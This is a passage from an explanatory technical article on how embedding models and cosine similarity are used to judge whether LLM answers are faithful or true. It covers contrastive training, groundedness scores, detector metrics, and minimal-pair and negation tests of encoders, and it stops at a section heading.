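# What embedding models miss when they judge the truthfulness of other models

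## How an embedding model comes to judge another model's answers

An embedding model, or sentence encoder, is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, so a computer can compare two texts by comparing their vectors. Search engines use this to find passages relevant to a query, and other programs use it to group documents or spot duplicates. In *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count at least 150 embedding models released in recent years.

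Developers also use embedding models to check the answers of large language models (LLMs), the text generators behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM sometimes hallucinates, meaning that it produces fluent text that is false or that the given source does not support. Nobody can check every answer by hand, and measuring how close an answer's vector is to that of a trusted text takes less work. But the vectors often reflect wording and topic more than meaning. Changing one name or adding "not" can make a correct sentence false while keeping its topic and almost all its wording, so the false sentence can still score as close to the trusted text.

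### From text to vector

A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the type of neural network also used in LLMs, then computes one vector for each token. Its attention mechanism mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector in "river bank" than in "bank loan".

A twelve-token sentence now has twelve vectors, and a comparison needs one. The merging step is pooling, which Zhang and colleagues write as a weighted sum:

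$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. Mean pooling gives every token the weight $1/n$. First-token pooling puts all the weight on a special marker at the start of the text. Last-token pooling puts it all on the final token, which suits encoders built from recent LLMs because only the final token's vector can draw on the whole text in those networks. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026), a test of four encoders on 1.6 million scientific papers, used last-token pooling for the Gemini and Qwen3 embedding models, as their developers recommend. After pooling, most programs also normalise the vector by dividing it by its length, so that only its direction matters.

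An embedding model needs contrastive training to place related texts close together. Developers feed the network pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, and adjust it so that the vectors of a pair move closer and the vectors of other texts move apart. Since paired texts tend to share many words as well as a topic, the training also rewards reliance on wording.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

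$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose an encoder with mean pooling gives "the", "sky" and "is" the vector (1, 0) each, "blue" the vector (0, 1) and "yellow" the vector (0, −1). The two colour words have a cosine of −1, the lowest possible. Averaging the four word vectors in each sentence gives (0.75, 0.25) for "The sky is blue" and (0.75, −0.25) for "The sky is yellow". The dot product of the two sentence vectors is 0.5625 − 0.0625 = 0.5, and the product of their lengths is 0.625, so their cosine is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. With nine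 shared words instead of three, it would be about 0.98.

Real encoders are less crude than this, because attention lets a changed word alter the vectors of its neighbours. It is less clear how much pooling loses in practice. *Focus On Facts* (2026), a project to train encoders that register factual changes, used last-token pooling because averaging may dilute a small change, but did not measure this effect. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) measured a related problem, in which averaging sends quite different sets of token vectors to nearly the same place. On their scale from 0 (no such collapse) to 1, the early transformer BERT averaged 0.396, and GTE, an encoder made from BERT by contrastive training, averaged 0.018. Most of the trained encoders did better than the networks they came from, though one popular small model did worse. But the test pairs came from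 random Wikipedia texts, which hardly ever differ by a single word, so the result is weak evidence that averaging would preserve a change like the yellow sky.

### The rival tools and what they cost

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts together as one input and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral to it. For "The sky is blue" and "The sky is yellow", the right output is "contradiction". Cosine similarity only measures how close the embeddings of two texts are, so it has no separate output for contradiction.

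An LLM judge is a language model prompted to read the texts and return a verdict. One version, which *ConSens* (2025) used for comparison, has GPT-4 Turbo list the main points of an answer and then checks what share of them the source supports. A long answer therefore takes several model calls.

An encoder needs one pass per text, while an NLI model needs one pass per pair of texts. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), which made the encoder approach popular, illustrates the difference with the task of finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. A network that takes sentences in pairs needs 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 passes, or about 65 hours on one graphics processor of the time. The paper's encoder needed 10,000 passes, which took about 5 seconds, plus a hundredth of a second to compute the cosines. The encoder has no such advantage when comparing one answer with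 one source, because it needs two passes and the NLI model needs one. It regains the advantage when a system has already stored the vectors of its documents, as most search systems have.

Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, estimate that their LLM judge cost roughly 100 times as much as the automatic scorers they compared it with. The judge also gave different results on repeated runs and failed to return a valid score for 72 of 480 items.

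There are other arguments for embeddings besides cost. Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* for banks, whose regulators expect an explanation of every model in use. They prefer scores from embeddings and NLI because an LLM judge may share the misconceptions of the model it grades, and its verdicts are opaque. The concern about shared misconceptions is fair, but embeddings are less transparent than this argument suggests. Anyone can recompute a cosine, but the vectors also come from a neural network, and nobody can tell from them why two sentences ended up close together.

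### Three ways to turn similarity into a verdict

**Answer against source.** In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents and the LLM answers from them. Sudjianto and colleagues define a groundedness score for such answers. It splits the answer into sentences $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and the retrieved text into sentences $c_1, \dots, c_n$, finds the closest source sentence for each answer sentence, and averages:

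$$S_{\text{groundedness}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{1 \le j \le n} \cos(a_i, c_j)$$

In the formula, $a_i$ and $c_j$ are the sentences' vectors. The method treats a high score as a sign that the source supports the answer. Because the score is an average, it can stay high even when one sentence scores low. Nine sentences at 0.95 and one at 0.40 average 0.895. The method therefore also flags the lowest-scoring sentence as a possible hallucination, but this helps only if the false sentence scores low. If the source contains "The sky is blue", the method will match "The sky is yellow" to it and may give it a high score.

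The same method gives a score for relevance when the sentences of the user's question replace the source. Other versions differ in small ways. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) embeds the whole answer and subtracts its highest cosine similarity with any retrieved document from one, so a high score marks the answer as suspect. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) compares sentences and uses the highest match to measure how well a cited page grounds an answer.

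A developer who has a reference answer can compare the model's answer with that instead. LlamaIndex is a toolkit for building LLM applications, and its documentation page *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* describes a function that passes an answer if its cosine similarity with the reference answer is at least 0.8. The page's example lowers the cutoff to 0.6 and compares "The sky is yellow." with the reference "The sky is blue." The score is 0.918, which would also have passed at 0.8. The page warns that "a high score does not imply the answer is always correct", since similarity mostly captures relevance.

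A developer with no source and no reference can ask the LLM the same question several times and check whether the answers match. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) lists such methods as one of four main ways to estimate a model's uncertainty. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly names the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C on one run, but names it as KRAS G12D on another. The paper's score, semantic entropy, uses entailment to group the sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. An encoder can group the answers with less compute, but it has to distinguish answers like these two, which differ by one letter.

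LLM agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, constantly rewrite, store and reuse text, and their developers want automatic checks on it. One such check, a similarity gate, embeds two texts, computes the cosine between them and passes or blocks the text by comparing that value with a fixed threshold. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) collects examples from working software.

| Component | Cosine cutoff | Decision it makes |
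|---|---|---|
| Drift guard in a production agent system | 0.60 | Is this rewrite still the same instruction? |
| LlamaIndex answer evaluator | 0.80 | Is this answer correct? |
| Semantic cache | 0.80 | May the system reuse this stored answer? |
| LangChain redundancy filter | 0.95 | Is this document redundant? |

Frias examined eleven candidate pieces of code and found nine real gates, with cutoffs from 0.30 to 0.95. That is a wide range for a cutoff meant to mark "close enough", though different jobs may call for different values.

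### Truth, faithfulness and agreement

Suppose a RAG system answers from an old encyclopedia that lists Pluto as the ninth planet. Asked how many planets orbit the Sun, the LLM replies "nine", which is faithful to its source but false. The correct answer, "eight", would be unfaithful to the source. The LLM's answers would still be false if it replied "nine" on ten runs out of ten, even though they would agree perfectly.

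A similarity score can be mistaken for a measure of whether an answer is true, whether it is faithful to a source, or whether it agrees with other answers. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific errors, follows the standard usage in defining factuality as agreement with the real world and faithfulness as consistency with the source, even if the source is wrong. An encoder that compares an answer with a retrieved document can at best measure faithfulness. It comes closer to measuring truth only when the other text is known to be correct, as a good reference answer is.

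Agreement among a model's answers is an even less direct measure of truth. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that an overconfident model can repeat the same error in every sample and so score high on consistency.

Similarity is only a proxy, even for faithfulness. Embedding-based detectors assume that a faithful output should lie close to its source, as Alansari and Luqman describe. For a detector to work, unfaithful outputs must also lie farther away. The first condition can hold without the second, as in the yellow sky example.

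### Measuring a detector

Researchers test a detector on answers that people have already labelled good or bad. For example, a detector might give four hallucinations suspicion scores of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.12, and five good answers scores of 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05.

AUROC is the probability that a random hallucination gets a higher score than a random good answer. The four hallucinations and five good answers here form 20 pairs. The two highest-scoring hallucinations score above all five good answers, the next scores above four and the last above three, so the hallucination scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, an AUROC of 0.85. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. For comparison, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat with confidence.

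AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but a detector needs one to decide which answers to flag. Coverage is the share of hallucinations it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good answers it flags. With a threshold of 0.22, the example detector flags two of four hallucinations and one of five good answers, so its coverage is 50% and its false positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.11 raises coverage to 100% and the false positive rate to 40%. A detector can reach 100% coverage by flagging every answer, or a 0% false positive rate by flagging none, so Sinha fixes coverage, usually at 95%, and reports the resulting false positive rate.

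The rates also don't reflect how common hallucinations are. If 50 answers in 1,000 contain hallucinations, the lower threshold flags all 50, along with 380 of the 950 good answers.

Ding and colleagues tested how well three methods predict human labels of whether a piece of evidence supports a sentence. They compared the AUROC of simple word overlap, cosine similarity from a small encoder (MiniLM), and a general-purpose NLI model.

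| Dataset | Word overlap | Cosine | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| VitaminC (short edited claims) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

No method was best on every dataset, and the NLI model fell from best in the first row to near chance in the second. An LLM judge, run on samples from the first four datasets, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 but was not the best on all four. Cosine similarity did best on AttributedQA, where it scored far above word overlap. But on four of the six datasets, word overlap did at least as well as cosine similarity, though sometimes by a margin too small to matter. VitaminC is closest to the yellow-sky example because its claims are short and edited. On that dataset,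 cosine similarity scored barely above chance, while the NLI model did much better.

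## What training on similar texts does and does not teach about truth

Cosine similarity scored barely above chance on the short edited claims in VitaminC. A likely reason is that developers train encoders on data that record which texts belong together, but rarely which texts are true.

### The contrastive loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly a network currently does its task. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, analysed a widely used contrastive loss:

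$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(y)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(y)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x_i^-)\cdot f(y)/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, and $x$ and $y$ are a positive pair, two examples that should end up close. The $x_i^-$ are $M$ random examples used as negatives. All vectors have length 1, so each dot product is a cosine. The temperature $\tau$ is positive, and lowering it makes the loss more sensitive to differences between cosines.

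Suppose the temperature is 0.1, the positive pair has a cosine of 0.9 and the only negative has a cosine of 0.5. The fraction is then 0.982 and the loss is 0.018. If the negative's cosine rises to 0.8, the fraction falls to 0.731 and the loss rises to 0.313. Training can then lower the loss by moving the positive pair closer together or the negative farther away.

Wang and Isola proved what happens as the number of negatives grows without limit. After subtraction of $\log M$, the loss approaches

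$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)\cdot f(y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\big[e^{f(x^-)\cdot f(x)/\tau}\big]\Big]$$

The left-hand term is lowest exactly when both members of every positive pair get the same vector, which is perfect alignment. The right-hand term is lowest when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere of possible directions, which is perfect uniformity, if any encoder can achieve that. The paper also gives a direct measure of each property:

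$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}\big]$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $t$ are positive. The alignment measure averages over positive pairs, and the uniformity measure averages over pairs of independent random examples. Lower values are better for both measures.

None of these formulas has a term for truth, so a false sentence such as "The sky is yellow" enters them in the same way as a true one. Truth can affect the vectors only through the developers' choice of texts, pairs and negatives.

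### What developers pair up

For images, a typical positive pair is two crops of the same photo, but text pairs have to come from other sources. In *UIBK-Embedding*, Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026) trained a search encoder partly on 35,000 pairs of duplicate questions from Quora, 246,000 pairs from the StackExchange forums and 131,000 pairs from scientific papers, such as a title with its abstract. They also used 39,000 Reddit posts, each paired with a reply, and a reply counts as a match for its post whether it is right or wrong.

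Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, used an LLM to generate roughly 150 million pairs of texts, for instance by inventing a search query for an existing document. For a later training stage, they kept about 12 million pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. This filter selects for similarity and does not check facts.

Many of these pairs also share words. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which presents a family of Romanian language models, describes making pairs by expanding short texts into longer ones. It reports that many of its positive pairs share substantial wording, though question-answer pairs overlap somewhat less.

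In search data, a text can count as a match even if it contradicts the query. *BEIR* (2021), a collection of tests for search systems, includes the dataset ArguAna, where the right match for an argument is its best counterargument. It also includes SciFact, where *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes the right match for a scientific claim as evidence that supports or refutes it. Developers also train on such data. For example, Abdallah and colleagues used FEVER, a fact-checking collection based on Wikipedia.

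An encoder that does well on these tasks must place a false claim close to the passage that refutes it. This helps with search, because someone who looks up a false rumour wants to find the page that debunks it. But it makes cosine similarity a poor guide to whether the passage supports the claim.

### Why a false answer can land near the true one

Marín (2026) argues in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* that the alignment term trains the network to give nearby vectors to texts that share a topic, vocabulary, names and a sentence frame, because positive pairs tend to share these features. A false answer can share all of them with the correct answer, so the two should end up close together.

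Marín's example is the question "What is the capital of Australia?" "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both Australian cities and fit the question. By this argument, the step from the question's vector to "Sydney" should be statistically indistinguishable from the step to "Canberra".

Training pulls positive pairs together, but it does not do this for all texts with similar wording, because the loss also pushes negatives away, especially the closest ones. At the temperature of 0.02 that Abdallah and colleagues used, a negative with a cosine similarity of 0.95 has about 6 billion times as much weight in the loss's sum as one at 0.5. If the false sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" appeared as a negative for a question about Australia's capital, training would push it strongly away from the question.

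The false sentence will seldom appear among the question's negatives by chance. Abdallah and colleagues started with a sample of 331 million pairs in batches of 16,384, and such training usually takes its negatives from the same batch. If only one other pair in the sample contained the false sentence, and the batches were random, about one in 20,000 of the batches containing the question would also contain that sentence.

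Developers therefore also search for hard negatives, meaning wrong matches that look right. Some of the candidates they find are correct matches that nobody labelled, so they filter them. For their forum and science pairs, Abdallah and colleagues dropped any candidate that scored above 95% of the positive's score. If the Canberra sentence scored 0.90, this rule would drop everything above 0.855, quite possibly including the Sydney sentence. The rule in *Qwen3 Embedding* ignores a negative only if it scores more than 0.1 above the positive, so the Sydney sentence would probably stay. How well Marín's argument holds may thus depend on which filtering rule developers use.

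Embedding models can also learn facts from their training pairs. Collections of questions and answers presumably pair the question about Australia's capital with Canberra more often than with Sydney, which would move the question's embedding closer to that of the right answer. Encoders built from LLMs also start with many facts the LLMs have already learned. Marín offers the two cities as an illustration rather than a measurement, so a particular encoder may well treat them differently.

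### What a small angle allows

If two answers do land close together, geometry limits how differently a cosine can score them. Let $a$ and $b$ be the unit vectors of the two answers, and $c$ the unit vector of a reference text. The difference between their scores is

$$\cos(a,c) - \cos(b,c) = a\cdot c - b\cdot c = (a-b)\cdot c$$

A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and $c$ has length 1. The difference is therefore at most the length of $a-b$, whose square is $a\cdot a + b\cdot b - 2\,a\cdot b = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$. This gives the bound

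$$|\cos(a,c) - \cos(b,c)| \le \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(a,b)}$$

The limit is $\sqrt{0.08}$, or about 0.28, for two answers with a cosine similarity of 0.96, and $\sqrt{0.02}$, or about 0.14, for a similarity of 0.99.

Even these limits overstate the gap for a useful reference, because the gap reaches its maximum only if the reference is nearly at right angles to both answers, and a useful reference lies much closer to them. The table also gives the limit when the correct answer scores 0.9 against the reference, and the exact drop when the reference has the same vector as the correct answer.

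| Cosine between the answers | Largest gap for any reference | Largest drop if the correct answer scores 0.9 | Drop if the reference equals the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

In the second row, a false answer scores at least 0.83 when the correct one scores 0.9, so both pass the LlamaIndex cutoff of 0.8. The false answer can also score higher than the correct one, because the bound limits only the size of the gap.

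AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be perfect if every false answer scored even 0.01 below every correct one. But correct answers also differ from their references in length and phrasing. If those differences make their scores range from 0.7 to 0.95, a drop of 0.01 is too small to identify a false answer reliably.

The bound limits plain cosine scores but not the scores of a trained classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each entry of a vector by a learned weight, which can be any size, and adds up the results. For example, the vectors (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98 with each other. Both score 0.995 against a reference at (1, 0), but a classifier with weights 0 and 100 scores them 10 and −10.

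This works only if the small difference is consistent across examples. The classifier also needs labelled examples to find the right weights, and it magnifies any noise in the same entry.

### Two different failures

A check that accepts "Sydney" as the capital of Australia may have failed for either of two reasons. The encoder may give Sydney and Canberra nearly the same vector. Or it may give them different vectors, but with nothing in them that indicates which city is the capital. Someone who has never heard of Australia can likewise see that the two names differ, but not which answer is right.

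How much each failure matters depends on how the encoder is used. If the program has the reference "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the reference supplies the fact and the encoder only needs to detect that the answer differs. A program that compares repeated answers from one LLM likewise only needs to detect that "Sydney" and "Canberra" disagree. A program with only the question and the answer also needs the fact itself, because both cities are equally relevant replies. Retraining an encoder on small factual edits may help it detect them, but cannot teach it facts that are missing from the training data.

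A classifier can also learn differences that have little to do with truth. On TruthfulQA, a classifier trained on the raw vectors separated true from false answers better than cosine similarity did, but Marín attributes this to writing style, since the true answers were longer and more hedged.

### Negation in the vector and in the cosine

Research on negation shows that vectors can encode a difference that barely affects their cosine similarity. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies CLIP, a pair of encoders that learn to give a photo and its caption nearby vectors, so that users can search for photos by typing a description.

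Across many kinds of object, pairs of searches such as "a dog" and "no dog" ranked photos almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order. Given one photo with the object and one without, the "no" search ranked the photo without it higher only 11% of the time. Scoring photos for the object and then reversing the scores ranked that photo higher 89% of the time.

Yet the word "not" clearly changed the text vectors. For each object, Alshehri and colleagues subtracted the vector for its name from the vector for "not" plus the name. These differences had a typical length of 0.31 and pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the differences for different objects. By the formula above, a length of 0.31 means that a name and its negation have a cosine of about 0.95.

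This "not" direction alone ranked photos without the object higher 70% of the time. But it shifted the scores very little, by −0.017 on average for photos with the object and +0.008 for the others. The object's name shifted the scores much more, toward photos with the object. In a separate test of negated searches, amplifying the part of the vector that the name did not account for raised the share of correct rankings from 12% to about 66%.

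The same method failed for "neither A nor B", which shows that a consistent signal in the vector can favour the wrong photos. The leftover part of the vector favoured photos that did show the objects, so amplifying it could not help.

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found a negation direction in CLIP's text encoder, using a linear classifier. The signal was clearer in the middle layers than in the late ones, so some of it may be lost before the final vector.

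CLIP compares captions with photos, so its results may not hold when both inputs are text. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) provides some direct evidence on text encoders. It found 13 entries of BERT's vectors that scored at least 0.8 on an index of how strongly an entry responds to negation, with a top score of 0.9987. But BERT was not trained contrastively, so this is weaker evidence about the encoders that developers use to compare texts.

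Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, tested two modern encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and bge-m3, and a multilingual BERT. They learned a typical rotation from a sentence's vector to that of its negation and applied it to new sentences in seven languages. The predicted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.788 with the real ones. This is weak evidence for a shared "not" direction, because a sentence's own vector may be just as close to its negation without any rotation.

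*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) supports the idea that cosine similarity can miss information in a vector. It computed sentence vectors in three ways and found that the cosines between the versions did not predict how well the versions performed on linguistic tasks. The information was in weighted combinations of the vectors' entries. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) starts from a similar hypothesis, that text encoders already capture negation but give it too little weight.

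Text encoders therefore probably register negation to some degree, but they may not register other factual changes as well. Adding "not" changes every sentence in a similar way, so one direction in the embedding space may capture much of its effect. Replacing Canberra with Sydney has little in common with replacing 1912 with 1915, so there may be no shared direction for a classifier to find. Detecting a "not" also doesn't settle whether a sentence is true, since "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" is correct.

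### Whether the limit lies in the loss or in the data

Marín's "working hypothesis" is that angles between embeddings cannot separate true from false answers with the same wording and frame, but this has not been proven for every contrastive encoder. In the paper's conclusion, Marín makes the stronger claim that detectors of this kind cannot catch such errors even in principle, which does not follow from the loss. A developer could pair true sentences with their paraphrases and use false variants as negatives, and the same loss would then push the true and false sentences apart. The encoder might still fail to separate them for facts outside its training data.

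The closest thing to a proof concerns image-text encoders. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) set out conditions that an ideal CLIP-type embedding space should meet. They prove that cosines in such a space cannot meet the conditions for negation if they represent basic image content correctly.

One of those conditions requires a text to be less similar to its own negation than any other text is. For example, "The sky is blue" would have to be farther from "The sky is not blue" than a soup recipe is. An answer checker has a much weaker requirement, which is to score the negated sentence below a faithful one. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a useful checker, even if we set aside the difference between images and text.

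Sun, Huang and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) place more of the blame on the data. They argue that embeddings should carry implicit meaning, such as what a speaker implies or which side the speaker takes. For instance, "Sam quit smoking" presupposes that Sam used to smoke. In their view, the usual training sets and benchmarks mostly reward overlap in wording and topic.

One paper tested 14 encoders on seven datasets of implied meaning, stance, and social or political meaning. A baseline using only which tokens a text contains averaged 62.2% accuracy, against 44.8% for random guessing. Eight older, BERT-like encoders averaged between 64.8% and 69.8%, while three built from LLMs reached 73.5% to 75.2%. The paper calls the gains over the baseline marginal, which fits the older encoders better than the LLM-based ones. None of the datasets tests factual truth, so the results are only indirect evidence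 about it.

Sun and colleagues consider the objection that surface meaning is enough for search and that LLMs can handle the rest. They reply that embeddings often determine which texts a later model receives, so whatever they miss may be lost. This argument is weaker when the task is to judge an answer, because a developer can give the answer and its source directly to an NLI model or an LLM judge, though this costs more.

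To fix this, they propose training on texts with similar wording but different implied meanings. The equivalent for factual truth would be training on pairs like the Sydney and Canberra sentences, and someone would have to know which sentence in each pair is true.

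## Sentence-pair tests with negation and shared wording

Pairs like the Sydney and Canberra sentences, which differ in one small edit, are called minimal pairs. Researchers use them to test whether an encoder registers the edit. The cosine between the two sentences is hard to interpret alone, because some encoders give nearly all texts high scores. A cosine of 0.95 indicates a close match if the encoder gives unrelated texts 0.2, but it means much less if the encoder gives them 0.9. Most tests therefore compare two cosines from the same encoder.

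### The triplet test

A triplet test uses an anchor, a paraphrase that keeps the anchor's meaning in other words, and a distractor that keeps most of the words but changes the meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, give this example:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Anchor | A motorcycle is parked inside of a building. |
| Paraphrase | The building contains the parked motorcycle. |
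| Distractor | A motorcycle is parked outside of a building. |

The distractor keeps seven of the anchor's eight words, and the paraphrase keeps only three. An encoder that tracks wording will place the distractor closer to the anchor, while one that tracks meaning will place the paraphrase closer. Rizwan and colleagues define the success rate over a set $D$ of triplets as

$$SR = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\delta(a,p) < \min\{\delta(a,d),\, \delta(p,d)\}\,\big]$$

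Here $\delta$ is the distance between two normalised vectors, which decreases as their cosine similarity increases. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An encoder succeeds if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the three distances were in random order, it would succeed a third of the time.

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser criterion called triplet accuracy. The anchor only has to be closer to the paraphrase than to the distractor, so guessing gives 50%.

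### Changes of entity, attribute and relation

Rizwan and colleagues tested two recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. For comparison, they took vectors from every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, which are ordinary LLMs without contrastive training.

Their data came from two collections. CounterFact consists of unfinished factual sentences, of which they used 5,000, with 25 triplets for each. SugarCrepe++ supplied 4,752 triplets of image captions. Its predecessor had only one correct caption per image, so *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024) added another in different words. The distractors contain five kinds of edit:

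| Edit | Anchor | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | clocks on the wall | clocks on the ceiling |
| Replace an attribute | open pizza boxes | closed pizza boxes |
| Replace a relation | parked inside a building | parked outside a building |
| Swap objects | holds a spoon, looks at a cupcake | looks at a spoon, holds a cupcake |
| Swap attributes | a hydrant with brown water | a brown hydrant with water |

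Both embedding models scored almost perfectly on CounterFact. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the edit changed the caption's main object, but struggled when it changed only an attribute or a relation.

The CounterFact result is less reassuring than it looks. One anchor is "Justin Fleming was originally from", with the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor "Andrew Durante is originally from". The paraphrase shares more words with the anchor than the distractor does, including the name, so an encoder can get this example right just by detecting that the distractor is about someone else. But an LLM that hallucinates Fleming's origin will usually keep the right person and name the wrong place, which makes its answer more like the harder SugarCrepe++ edits.

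The ordinary LLMs also failed to distinguish shared wording from shared meaning at every depth, most around the middle layers. Averaging their token vectors generally worked better than taking the last one, especially on CounterFact. This is some evidence against the worry that averaging dilutes small changes, though these networks weren't trained to represent a whole sentence in its last token.

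Shared wording can also mislead measures that compare the vectors of individual tokens. BERTScore, a common measure of summary quality, matches each token in one text with its closest counterpart in the other. For each of 500 news articles, Rizwan and colleagues had an LLM write a text that reused the article's words but was about something else. BERTScore rated this text at least as highly as the real summary for 64% of the articles.

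An idiom's meaning also differs from the literal meaning of its words. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) used 32,200 English and Portuguese sentences to test whether models give "eager beaver" a vector closer to that of "hardworking person" than to that of "impatient rodent". The models tested relied too much on the component words.

### How much the paraphrase matters

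Li and colleagues tested 29 encoders with distractors that a program wrote. The program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph and generates a new sentence from it. For instance, it can turn "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". An NLI model then checks that the new sentence contradicts the old one. Two annotators checked 200 of the pairs and agreed that the meaning had changed in nearly all of them.

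The paraphrases from PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs with very similar wording, had an average word similarity of 0.9, and those that ChatGPT wrote had 0.4. The scores below combine triplet accuracy with AUROC, and guessing would give about 0.5.

| Encoder | PAWS paraphrases | ChatGPT paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
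| LaBSE | 0.97 | 0.54 |

All 29 encoders scored lower with the ChatGPT paraphrases, and six fell below 0.5. The program made the same kinds of edits in both sets, so the paraphrases probably explain most of the difference. Correct LLM answers often reword their source heavily, so an encoder used to check them can score them lower than false answers that copy the source's wording.

Li and colleagues also compared their ranking with that of MTEB, a large general benchmark for embedding models. The rank correlation was only 0.54, so a high MTEB rank is a weak guide to performance on such edits.

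Tests can also make shared wording useless as a clue. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) mixed sentence pairs like "flights from Oslo to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Oslo" with true paraphrases, matching the two groups for word overlap. On 900 English pairs, 19 encoders reached AUROCs of only about 0.55 to 0.70. E5-Mistral-7B, an encoder built from an LLM, scored 0.61.

LLMs did far better when they read both sentences as one input. A linear classifier trained on a middle-layer vector from this joint input scored about 0.90 to 0.96 for Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with at least 1.5 billion parameters. The score fell to near chance when Deng replaced one of the sentences with an unrelated one, so the classifier relied on the relation between the two.

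Models that read both sentences together still need suitable training. Some rerankers, models that read a query and a passage together to sort search results, scored only 0.55 to 0.64, while the best reached 0.94.

Deng also tested whether a classifier could recover the distinction from separate vectors. For one small encoder, a linear classifier raised the AUROC only from 0.59 to 0.61. A small neural network reached 0.72 to 0.75 on separate vectors from LLMs, but it needed 49,000 labelled pairs. Separate vectors therefore contain some of the information, but it is much harder to extract than the "not" direction in CLIP.

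A linear classifier that received the two vectors side by side also scored near chance. Deng presents this as strong evidence that separate vectors lack the information. But such a classifier adds up a score for each sentence separately and cannot compare the two, so it would probably have failed on any vectors.

### Four kinds of edit in 275 languages

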